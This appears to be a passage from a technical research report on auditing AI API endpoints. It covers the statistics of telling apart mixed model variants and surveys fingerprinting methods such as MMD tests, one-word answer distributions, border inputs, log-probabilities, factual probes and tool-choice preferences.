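Choosing good prompts does not remove the main obstacle, which a coin-flip prompt shows clearly. Suppose an auditor asks an endpoint to flip a coin and answer with one word. Model A answers heads 80% of the time and model B 20% of the time. The gateway sends each request to A or B with equal probability, independently of all other requests. The chance that a single answer is heads is

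½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5

Routing and sampling start afresh each time, so the answers are independent. Any sequence of n answers therefore has probability (½)ⁿ. A single model that answers heads exactly half the time also gives each sequence probability (½)ⁿ.

A clustering algorithm, or any other statistical method, can use only this sequence. If it reports two variants 90% of the time when A and B share the traffic, it will do so just as often when one fair model answers everything. Collecting more answers cannot help, because the probabilities are the same in both cases for every n.

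The figure of 80% is realistic. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of heads in several openly available models, using 50 wordings of a coin-flip prompt. Every model leaned towards heads. Models not trained to follow instructions generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, even when the prompt described a coin with a different bias. A model that strongly prefers tails, like B, seems to be rare, but two models that both prefer heads can also look like one. For example, models at 80% and 60% with equal shares are indistinguishable from one model at 70%.

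The same holds for long answers and for any number of variants. On any prompt, the weighted average of the variants' distributions is itself a probability distribution, so a single system could produce it. That system could even write token by token, at each step averaging the variants' probabilities for the next token and giving more weight to variants more likely to have written the text so far.

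If one answer contains two flips and the gateway sends the whole request to A or to B, the answer is "heads, heads" with probability ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.34. A single model can match this probability by starting with heads half the time and following heads with another heads 68% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. Longer answers may contain more clues for an auditor who has trusted samples for comparison, but patterns within an answer cannot by themselves prove that the service uses several models.

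Vandermeulen and Scott (2016) point out in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* that ungrouped draws from a mixture are the same as draws from a single distribution, which many different mixtures could produce. Statisticians usually avoid this problem by assuming a shape for each component, such as a bell curve. A sample with two separate humps then counts as two components, because a bell curve has only one. No comparable rule exists for a language model's answers. An auditor with trusted samples from every candidate model can often estimate each model's share of the answers, but this requires already having a list of the possible variants.

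### What pairs of calls reveal

The auditor can recover the count if they know that certain calls reached the same variant. Suppose the auditor sends the coin-flip prompt in pairs, and both calls in a pair go to A or both go to B. Both answers are heads with probability 0.34, by the same calculation as for two flips in one answer. A single fair model would give two heads in separate calls with probability only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it has no memory of the first call when it answers the second.

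*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which describes a method for auditing gateways, distinguishes dependence between tokens in one answer from dependence between separate calls. Each token depends on the ones before it, but separate calls to the same system should be independent. If they aren't, something hidden must connect them, possibly a shared variant.

The strength of the dependence follows a simple formula. If one variant answers heads with probability a and has routing share w, and the other answers heads with probability b, then

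P(both heads) − P(heads)² = w(1 − w)(a − b)²

For A and B this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.09, which is the gap between 0.34 and 0.25. The two answers in a pair agree 68% of the time instead of 50%, and about 46 pairs are enough to detect that with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Because the difference between the variants is squared, similar variants are much harder to detect. If A and B answered heads 55% and 45% of the time, the answers would agree only 50.5% of the time, and the auditor would need about 62,000 pairs. Using a probe on which the variants differ sharply therefore helps far more than making more calls with a poor one.

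The two calls in each pair must also actually share a variant. If the gateway routes them independently, two heads will come up 25% of the time, as they would with one fair model. Independent answers are therefore weak evidence that only one variant exists, unless the auditor has good reason to trust the grouping. Calls could be grouped by session or by short time window. Follow-up messages in one conversation are unsuitable because the software usually sends the earlier text along with each new request, so even a single model's second answer can depend on its first.

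Dependence has innocent causes too:

- Caching: A gateway may store an answer and return it again when the same prompt arrives. If this happened to the second call in 36% of pairs, one fair model would give two heads 34% of the time, exactly like A and B.
- Load: Calls sent close together meet similar traffic. If a provider reduced a model's reasoning effort at busy times, answers from the same period would resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues show that effort can matter a good deal. When they asked the model gpt-oss-120b for random digits, 41% of its answers began with 274 at minimal effort, against 8% at high effort.
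- Drift: A provider may replace one model with another halfway through the audit. Calls from the same hour then share a model even though only one was ever in service at a time.

An auditor can look for these causes by varying the time between calls and comparing groups from different hours. Adding a random number to every prompt would bypass a cache that matches exact prompts, but it could also shift the answers, as changing little more than punctuation did in Acharyya's experiment.

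### How many answers each group needs

Pairs of answers can show that the coin-flip endpoint has more than one variant, but not how many. All four endpoints in this table answer heads half the time. The last four columns show the probability that every answer in a group is heads.

| Chance of heads for each variant (routing share) | One answer | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (all requests) | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
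| 80% (1/2), 20% (1/2) | 50% | 34% | 26% | 20.6% |
| 95% (4/13), 30% (9/13) | 50% | 34% | 28.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% (18%), 50% (64%), 0% (18%) | 50% | 34% | 26% | 22% |

Pairs cannot separate the last three endpoints. Groups of three separate the two endpoints with two variants from each other, but the endpoint with three variants still looks the same as the even split between 80% and 20%. Groups of four separate all three.

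Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved a version of this that holds for any kind of data and components of any shape. If m variants share the traffic, groups of 2m − 1 answers are always enough to rule out every other mixture of m or fewer variants, but groups of 2m − 2 sometimes are not. In a 2016 paper, they added that groups of 2m answers rule out every other mixture, however many variants it has, and that groups of 2m − 1 sometimes do not.

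With 2m − 1 answers per group, an auditor can say that there are at least m variants, because m is the smallest number that fits the data. With one more answer per group (2m), the auditor can say that there are exactly m. For two variants these group sizes are three and four, as in the table, and for ten variants they are 19 and 20.

Much smaller groups are enough if the variants' distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights allowed. Vandermeulen and Scott show that three answers per group then support "at least m" and four support "exactly m", however large m is. Three or more coin-flip variants can't meet this condition, because with only two outcomes, any third variant's distribution is a weighted sum of the first two. In the table's last row, for example, the variant at 50% is the average of those at 100% and 0%.

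Probes with more possible answers do better. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, point out that distributions picked at random are almost certain to be linearly independent, provided there are no more of them than there are possible answers. If an auditor asks for a random digit, up to ten such variants need only four answers per group, whereas coin flips would need 20. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher also cover cases in between, where every set of k variants is linearly independent but the full set is not. Groups of n answers then support "at least m" if

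(k − 1)n ≥ 2m − 1

With k = 2, which holds for any set of different variants, this gives the general figure of 2m − 1. For "exactly m", n must be even and (k − 1)(n − 1) must be at least 2m − 2. Ten variants can therefore still be counted with groups of four if every seven of them are independent.

Real variants are not picked at random, however, and a model at 4-bit precision may answer almost exactly like the same model at 16 bits. The two distributions are then mathematically independent, but so close that the auditor would need a huge number of groups to tell them apart.

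Pairs of answers are enough for an exact count if each variant sometimes gives an answer that none of the others can give. This is a simple case of a condition called joint irreducibility, for which Vandermeulen and Scott prove that two answers per group determine the mixture. Sampling cut-offs might create such answers, because they set the probability of some tokens to zero. Without cut-offs, two models can usually produce all the same texts, even if some are rare, so an auditor should not rely on finding such answers.

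All these results concern how large each group must be, and assume that the auditor knows the exact distribution over groups. In a real audit, the auditor has to estimate it. To distinguish the two endpoints in the table that have two variants, the auditor would need about 150 groups of three, and more if the variants were more alike. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) describes a method whose estimates approach the true components as the number of groups grows, but this consistency guarantees accuracy only for very large samples.

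The theorems also require a finite number of variants and answers within a group that are independent once the variant is fixed. A cache would violate this independence. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher mention the broader de Finetti's theorem, which covers infinite sequences whose order doesn't matter. Any such sequence behaves like independent draws made after one hidden random choice, but that choice may vary continuously. If a provider adjusted the sampling temperature smoothly with traffic, calls made at the same moment would be dependent, but there would be no distinct variants to count.

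### Clusters of ideas and styles

The opposite error, counting one model as several, can happen without unusual routing. If a model answers a question with a numbered list half the time and with a paragraph the other half, its answers form two clearly separate clusters. The single fair coin-flip model likewise produces a cluster of heads and a cluster of tails. When A and B share the traffic, the same two clusters appear, but each contains answers from both models. In the long run, A writes 80% of the heads and B writes the other 20%.

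Pairs of separate calls to the same variant would show whether lists and paragraphs come from one model or two variants. If one model picks either style with equal probability on each call, both calls give lists 25% of the time. If one variant always writes lists and another always writes paragraphs, and each pair is equally likely to reach either variant, both calls give lists 50% of the time. The distance between the clusters doesn't affect this test.

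Experiments with known models show that the number of clusters can differ widely from the number of models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and plotted the results in two dimensions. The plot had two prominent regions, a larger one where the answers called time a river and a smaller one where they called it a weaver. An auditor who counted those regions would have reported two models instead of 25.

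On 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Answers from the same model were not much more alike, with an average similarity above 80% in 79% of cases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Clustering such answers by meaning would tend to merge models that often produce the same ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that the two regions were partly a result of plotting the answers in two dimensions. When they repeated the experiment with 15 models and 12 topics, two dimensions kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in the answers. In the full data, three clustering methods found between 4 and 52 clusters, depending on the method and the topic. For metaphors about time, the three methods found 31, 11 and 14 clusters.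 The last figure is close to the true number of models, but an auditor who had only the answers would have no reason to prefer it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also applied the methods to answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 other models. The method that had found 31 clusters among 15 models now found 42 or 44, depending on how much of each embedding it used. On sets of 15 of these models, it found between 16 and 18. These counts are surprisingly close to the true numbers, and the clusters may partly correspond to the models in that collection. But the other two methods found only five and four clusters among the same 43 models. An auditor who didn't know the true number couldn't tell whether a count was correct because the method worked or by coincidence.

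Several models can look like one partly because they give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues took 50 answers from each of 15 models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 answers, so at least 13 of the models must have used it. A cluster of river metaphors would therefore combine most of the models.

The same answers include an example of one model using different styles. In 132 of them, the model offered several metaphors instead of choosing one. Five models wrote most of these lists, but those five gave 250 answers in total, so a large share of their answers must have been single metaphors. An auditor who clustered the answers by format would have split at least one model in two.

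### Many texts at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable token, which should give one fixed text for each prompt. In the coin-flip example, A would always answer heads and B always tails, so two different answers would prove that there were at least two variants. The method could still undercount, since models with 80% and 60% probabilities of heads would both always answer heads. Zhang and colleagues note that repeating a prompt adds no evidence about a system that always returns the same text. But if real systems were deterministic at temperature zero, the number of distinct texts for a prompt would be a safe minimum for the number of variants.

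AI services are usually not deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which one model, Qwen3-235B, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. An auditor who assumed that each distinct text came from a different variant would have counted 80 variants of a single model.

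All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Later splits brought the total to 80 distinct texts. Each split can double the number of texts, so as few as seven two-way splits could account for all 80. The auditor's count therefore depends on where they stop reading, rising from one after 102 tokens to two after 103 and 80 by the end.

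One model can give different answers to the same prompt because of how computers add numbers. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and its low-level programs, called kernels, may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. That size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues the text from a different token.

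Thinking Machines Lab rejects the more common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The server would return the same answers every time if it received exactly the same batch of requests. Individual customers see random variation because other customers' traffic changes the batch.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answers at temperature zero can also change with the number and version of the graphics processors. The problem is worse for reasoning models, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. Under the strict definition, even the same model on a busier server could count as a separate variant. Load also makes calls dependent on each other, since two requests sent at the same moment are more likely to run under the same conditions and get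 the same text.

The remedy is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in the model that depend on the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. But in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took about 62% longer (42 seconds instead of 26), even after some improvement to the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used inference engine, has adopted these kernels as an option and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

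If a provider used such kernels on identical hardware, two different outputs for the same prompt at temperature zero would be good evidence that it serves more than one system. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a provider uses these kernels, and providers have a reason not to because the kernels are slower.

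## Which features of the outputs reveal their source

The number of distinct texts is a poor guide to the number of variants, so an auditor needs a measurable feature of the outputs that differs more between variants than between repeated samples from one variant. It should also differ more between variants than between topics, or between settings the auditor has decided to tolerate.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) collected one-word answers from 165 models and compared them using a distance that runs from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one deployment's answers, 0.227 between two providers' deployments of the same model, and 0.463 between different models. One-word answers therefore separate models much better than they separate providers, although about three in ten of the same-model pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs.

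In ordinary traffic, topic would hide these differences. Two models' answers about gardening would normally be closer in meaning to each other than to either model's answers about tax, so an auditor who clustered answers to everyday requests would mostly group them by topic. If the prompt is fixed, every answer has the same topic, and the remaining differences come from the served system or from sampling. Gao and colleagues apply this rule by setting the similarity between answers to different prompts to zero.

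How well outputs reveal their source also depends on the prompt. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, point out that one model writes very different texts when asked repeatedly for a romantic poem, while all models give nearly the same answer when asked who won a particular Nobel Prize. They prefer questions that lead to one stable line of reasoning, such as a product comparison for a buyer with several fixed constraints. Different models phrase such an answer differently, but its structure changes little when the same model answers again.

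### Whole answers, position by position

Gao and colleagues compare whole answers using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It needs a kernel, which is a function k that scores the similarity of two answers. Theirs derives from the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ, so k is the number of positions at which the two answers have the same token. If y and y′ are independent answers from system P, and z and z′ are independent answers from system Q, then

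MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over many draws. The first two terms measure how similar each system's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar they are to the other system's answers.

Suppose P answers "a river" half the time and "a thief" half the time, while Q answers "a river" or "the river" equally often. Two answers from P always agree on the first word and agree on the second half the time, so they average 1.5 matches. Two answers from Q also average 1.5. An answer from P and one from Q agree on each word half the time, so they average 1. The MMD is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 1 = 1. If Q were identical to P, all three averages would be 1.5 and the MMD would be 0.

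This kernel compares how often each token appears at each position, but not which tokens appear together. If P wrote "a river" and "the thief" equally often, and Q wrote "a thief" and "the river" equally often, the MMD would be 0 even though they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because exact texts rarely repeat in a small sample.

Estimated distances are rarely exactly zero, even between identical systems. A permutation test estimates how large a distance chance alone would produce. The auditor pools the answers, splits them randomly into two groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If the original distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the systems are identical, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

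Gao and colleagues mapped the distances between their 13 models using 2,500 answers per model, ten times as many as in the usual audit, which costs less than a dollar. They then ordered the models with a clustering algorithm. Models from the same family mostly ended up together, whatever their size, though some generations of GPT were far apart. The distance therefore contains information about a model's origin, but the algorithm received each model's answers as a separate, labelled batch, which an auditor of a mixed endpoint would not have.

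Comparing positions also makes the method sensitive to formatting. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes an endpoint that dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. The Hamming test flagged the endpoint in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

The same paper offers an alternative for auditors who can run the genuine model themselves. They send each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once and to their own copy 100 times. The copy then scores every answer. At each step, it ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores, as a fraction r between 0 and 1. If the endpoint matches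 the copy, these fractions should spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of prompts and the rᵢ are in ascending order. With two prompts, fractions of 0.25 and 0.75 give the lowest possible value, about 0.04, while fractions of 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.50.

The researchers averaged the rank test's power across substitution rates from 0% to 100% of the answers. Against 4-bit weights, the average was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama, compared with 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 for the Hamming test. Against 8-bit Gemma and Mistral, the rank test averaged 0.049, which is what a test that can't detect substitution would average with a 5% false-alarm rate.

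### One-word answers and near-ties

Long answers contain many tokens that any competent model would write. Bruckner's prompts instead ask for one arbitrary word, such as a random number, letter, colour, animal or city. Models strongly favour certain answers to these prompts, and the favoured answers differ between models. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. GPT-4o varied between 42, 37 and 57, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

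Bruckner used ten such tasks in four languages, for 40 prompts in all, and sent each prompt 15 or 30 times at temperature 1. With some extra calls at temperature zero, the survey produced about 326,000 answers and cost $34.44. The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), averaged over the prompts:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

For each possible answer, p and q are its probabilities under the two models, and m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 if the models have the same distribution and 1 if they never give the same answer. For the two coin-flip models that answer heads 80% and 20% of the time, m is 0.5 and the divergence is about 0.28.

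The auditor accepts a claimed identity if the distance is below a threshold. Raising the threshold means accepting more impostors, while lowering it means rejecting more genuine models. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. It was 7.3% with all 40 prompts (about 600 calls), 10.6% with eight prompts (about 120 calls), and 23.3% with a single prompt.

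Two halves of one model's answers were 0.140 apart because about 15 answers per prompt are too few to reproduce its distribution exactly. Smaller groups would be even further apart, so an auditor who clusters groups of different sizes has to allow for group size, or small groups will look like separate variants.

Bruckner also tried clustering the models. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. But when Bruckner cut the tree of distances into 19 clusters to match the number of family labels, the adjusted Rand index was only 0.023, hardly better than random grouping. This was partly because one of the labels was a catch-all for 17 unrelated models. Still, a distance measure that works well for comparing pairs of models can produce poor clusters. Further training can also move a model away from its original family. One Nvidia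 model derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

The method needs answers that the model gives without reasoning first, because hidden reasoning changes the distribution of the final word. Bruckner therefore excluded models that must reason before they answer, including OpenAI's o-series.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses even shorter exchanges, but picks prompts whose outputs are unstable. Its method, B3IT, looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score. A low temperature makes the outputs on these prompts extremely sensitive to small changes in the scores, because it magnifies the effect of any gap between the top two.

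Suppose the two tokens are tied, and an update then raises the first token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of calls to detect. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%. If the first token's score had already been 1 higher than the second's, the first token would have been almost certain at these low temperatures both before and after the update, so the auditor would have seen no change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change grows without limit if there is a tie and falls to zero if there is none.

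Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and varying server load create many near-ties that act like them. To find these border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that return more than one answer. With 1,000 prompts, the researchers found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints they searched. The auditor then collects 50 baseline answers to each of five border inputs, and later needs only three new answers to each to check for a change. The auditor measures change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of answer frequencies.

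The researchers tested B3IT on altered copies of nine open models. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. B3IT reached 0.90, and 0.87 on copies altered by a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, a version of the Hamming test at temperature zero reached 0.61.

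Border inputs tend to be specific to one model. If a prompt was a border input at one provider, the odds that it was also one at another provider were 2.4 times as high when the provider served the same model, but only 1.07 times as high when it served a different one. An auditor who wants to compare unknown variants should therefore search for border inputs on the endpoint itself. If several variants share the traffic, the search would also find prompts that each variant answers consistently but on which the variants disagree. These would be excellent probes for counting variants, as long as the auditor could group the calls.

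### Numbers returned with each answer

Some endpoints return numbers along with the text, and these behave more like the impression of a die than the text does. The method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of up to 20 leading candidates. After ten calls in each of two periods, it averages the log-probability of each token and calculates

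S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. If a reply leaves out a token that other replies include, the method fills in the lowest log-probability in that reply. Suppose there were only two tokens, with averages of −0.2 and −1.9 in the first period and −0.3 and −1.6 in the second. S would be (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. A permutation test then shows whether ordinary fluctuation could explain it.

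Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered copies of five models, running other requests in the same batches to imitate real traffic. The AUC was 0.915, against 0.670 for the Hamming test. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. The method could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand. It would miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens answers at busy times.

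Log-probabilities also make it possible to count models from single replies, which the answers alone don't allow. In the coin-flip example, every reply from model A would put the log-probability of heads near −0.22, and every reply from model B would put it near −1.61. The auditor would see two clusters without grouping any calls. But the values fluctuate with load and hardware, so clusters that are close together might come from different machines running the same weights.

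Most endpoints also report how many tokens the prompt contained, for billing. The count depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and on any hidden text the service adds. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tests whether these counts show that two models belong to the same family. Chen sent 30 texts to both models and, for each text, subtracted one model's count from the other's. The score is the share of texts with the most common difference. If one model reports 10, 14 and 21 tokens and the other reports 17, 21 and 28, the difference is always 7 and the score is 1. This would suggest that both use the same tokenizer and that one service adds seven tokens to every prompt.

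Chen set the threshold using 12 pairs of models, on which the test made no errors. Same-family pairs scored at least 0.79 and different-family pairs at most 0.53. Chen then fixed the threshold at 0.725 and applied it to 12 new pairs. Six gave no usable result because of rate limits, account restrictions or missing counts. Four of the other six were same-family pairs, and the test recognised only two of them, a sensitivity of 50%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from 15% to 85%, but the perfect result clearly did not carry over. In the two pairs the test missed, one of Qwen models and one of DeepSeek models, the differences varied from text to text. Models can share a family name without sharing a tokenizer or a prompt template, and the first 12 pairs happened to include no clear example of this.

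Token counts can still help an auditor who counts configurations. If the same prompt is sometimes counted as 12 tokens and sometimes as 37, the endpoint probably processes requests in at least two ways. Identical counts are much weaker evidence of a single variant, and a dishonest gateway operator could rewrite the counts.

### Facts, tools and writing habits

Some features, such as a model's factual knowledge, are meant to change only when the model changes. Nearly every model gets common facts right, and a model asked about very obscure ones gives a different guess each time. Other facts fall in between, and a model can only just recall them or gets them wrong the same way each time. *KBF* collects questions about these in-between facts that have numerical answers.

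In a test with four models, each model repeated its own recorded answers to these borderline questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. For common facts, other models agreed 78% to 96% of the time, so the answers did little to distinguish the models. For very obscure facts, even the original model repeated its own answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

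The auditor asks the genuine model to propose names and values, repeats the questions with different prompts and settings, and keeps those with stable answers. In a further round, the auditor measures how often the model contradicts its recorded answers. GPT-5.4 did so on about 1.6% of 317 questions. To be cautious, the auditor uses the 99% upper confidence bound on this rate, about 4%, and flags an endpoint only if its number of mismatches would be improbable at that rate. For 317 questions, the threshold is about 20 mismatches.

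The researchers tested the method on 16 commercial endpoints. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute came from the same price tier or a cheaper one, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself. That total excludes the other 85 possible substitutions, which used a more expensive model, because a provider would gain little from making them. The method caught most of those but not all, which matters to an auditor who wants to count every variant. An audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. Chen's result shows why a perfect score should be checked on new models. The researchers ran such a test in September 2026 with fresh questions and a larger set of models, and again had no false alarms, in 28 tests.

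Models that work as agents can call software tools, and they choose some tools more often than others that do the same job. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. It shuffles the order of the tools and keeps their descriptions similar in length and structure, so that neither can explain the choice. An audit compares two models on 20 such tasks, with 50 calls per task. It sums the squared differences between the models' choice frequencies, which gives an MMD with a kernel that scores 1 for the same choice on the same task and 0 otherwise.

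This test separated all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarm when it compared a model with itself. It also separated all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models. With half the calls, spread over ten tasks, it still separated 99.84% of the 630 pairs, but with 100 calls spread over 20 tasks it separated only 66%. Replacing the tool names with random strings made no difference on the 12 models the researchers tried.

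Models with a shared history also tend to be closer together. For seven of eight families, the average distance between models from different families was 1.8 to 3.0 times the average distance between models within the family. The exception was Hermes, whose developer applied one training recipe to three different base models. Each Hermes model was closer to its own base than to the other two. An auditor who clustered by tool choice would probably group such models by base instead of by brand.

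Writing habits identify models too. Bruckner cites a classifier by Sun and colleagues that assigned full chat answers to one of five models with 97% accuracy. AdaptPrint handles a longer list of candidates and an unknown system prompt. It asks the service and 27 known candidate models the same question from the service's own field. It also tests how the candidates continue the service's answer and respond to follow-up questions about it. It then picks the candidate whose responses are most similar to the service's. Across 18 system prompts, this pick was correct 80.6% of the time, and the right model was among the top five 92.1% of the time.

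The approach starts from the service's own answer because a model tends to assign high probability to its own writing. Li and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of four models and calculated the probability of every answer under all four. Each model generally gave the highest probabilities to its own answers, even though the answers were generated at several temperature settings.

### Matching the feature to the kind of variant

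The best feature depends on which differences the auditor wants to count:

| Feature | Responds to | Largely ignores | Gives a distance between two unidentified groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at each position (Hamming) | 4-bit weights and sometimes 8-bit, fine-tuning, hidden prompts, temperature | 16-bit versus 32-bit weights | Yes |
| Token ranks under a local copy | 4-bit weights, hidden prompts | 8-bit weights in some models | No |
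| One-word answers | Change of model | Many changes of provider | Yes |
| Border inputs | Almost any change | Little, by design | Yes, on shared prompts |
| First-token log-probabilities | Almost any change, including infrastructure | Changes that affect only later tokens | Yes |
| Borderline facts | Change of model | System prompts, temperature | Only if adapted |
| Tool choice | Change of model | Most hidden prompts | Yes |
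| Writing habits | Change of model | Reduced precision | Only through scores for known models |

The choice of feature affects how often a hidden prompt makes the same model look like a different one. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five models the same and added one of three system messages: a single space, a standard sentence about being a helpful assistant, or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. In these 15 trials, the Hamming test reported a different model ten times, the rank test eight times and the tool test once. The Hamming test flagged three of the five models when the message was only a single space.

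KBF reports a similar comparison, using six combinations of role prompt, temperature and added documents on five models. Its method raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while the Hamming test raised 29. In both studies the designers of the winning method chose the conditions, and five models is a small sample, but the gaps are large and in the same direction.

These results are false alarms only if the auditor is counting models. Under the strict definition, the same weights with a different hidden prompt are a separate variant, so the Hamming test correctly separated them and the tool test missed a real difference. Neither feature is better in general, and an auditor could use both. If an endpoint's answers form three clusters by wording but only one by tool choice, the most likely explanation is one model in three configurations. If both features give three clusters with the same members,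 three different models become much more plausible.

### Distances that clustering can use

Nearly all these methods were designed to match an endpoint to a reference or to monitor it for changes. But to count variants, an auditor needs a measure of distance between any two groups of answers of unknown origin. The Hamming and tool-choice MMDs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the total variation distance and the log-probability statistic S all provide one.

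The rank test requires a trusted local copy, which produces every score. KBF measures disagreement with one model's recorded answers, so two endpoints could each disagree with the record on 30% of the questions and still differ from each other. An auditor could adapt it by comparing two groups' answers directly, on questions that get consistent answers within each group. AdaptPrint compares a service with a list of known models. Its similarity scores could serve as coordinates for clustering, but two variants that resemble the same known model would be hard to separate.

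The MMD formula gives a squared distance, so the auditor should take its square root before clustering, as with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Without this step, the distances can break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For example, three points in a row, one unit apart, have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, so the direct route between the outer points would be twice as long as the route through the middle. Estimates of the MMD from small samples can fall slightly below zero, and the auditor should treat these as zero.

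All the text-based distances require far larger groups than the three or four answers that can be enough in theory. The theorems about small groups combine evidence from a very large number of groups, whereas a distance between two groups uses only the answers in those two. The Hamming test normally uses 250 answers from each group, the tool test uses 1,000, and Bruckner's smaller version uses about 120. Before calculating any of these distances, the auditor has to collect that many answers that almost certainly came from one variant.

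## Grouping outputs, clustering the groups and choosing the number of clusters

After grouping the answers and measuring the distances between groups, an auditor still needs to turn those distances into a count. No published study appears to have counted the variants behind a single endpoint without a list of candidates. The procedure in this section therefore combines methods developed for comparing endpoints, sorting coins and clustering data in general. There is evidence for each method, but apparently nobody has tested the combination on a real service.

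### Sorting by unknown source in other fields

Forensic researchers have also grouped photographs and texts by source without knowing the sources in advance. Photographs are fairly easy to group because the pixels in a camera's sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, which leaves the same faint noise pattern in every photograph from that camera. A program can cluster the photographs by correlating these patterns. Sorting anonymous texts by author is closer to sorting a model's answers, because an author's habits show up only as frequencies, and two texts on the same subject can be more alike than two texts by the same author.

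Girish and colleagues (2021) sorted synthetic images from generators that were not in their initial training data. They trained a network on images from known generators, set aside the images that fitted none of them, clustered those, and repeated the process, treating the new clusters as generators. The network learned from the initial labelled images which features distinguish one generator from another.

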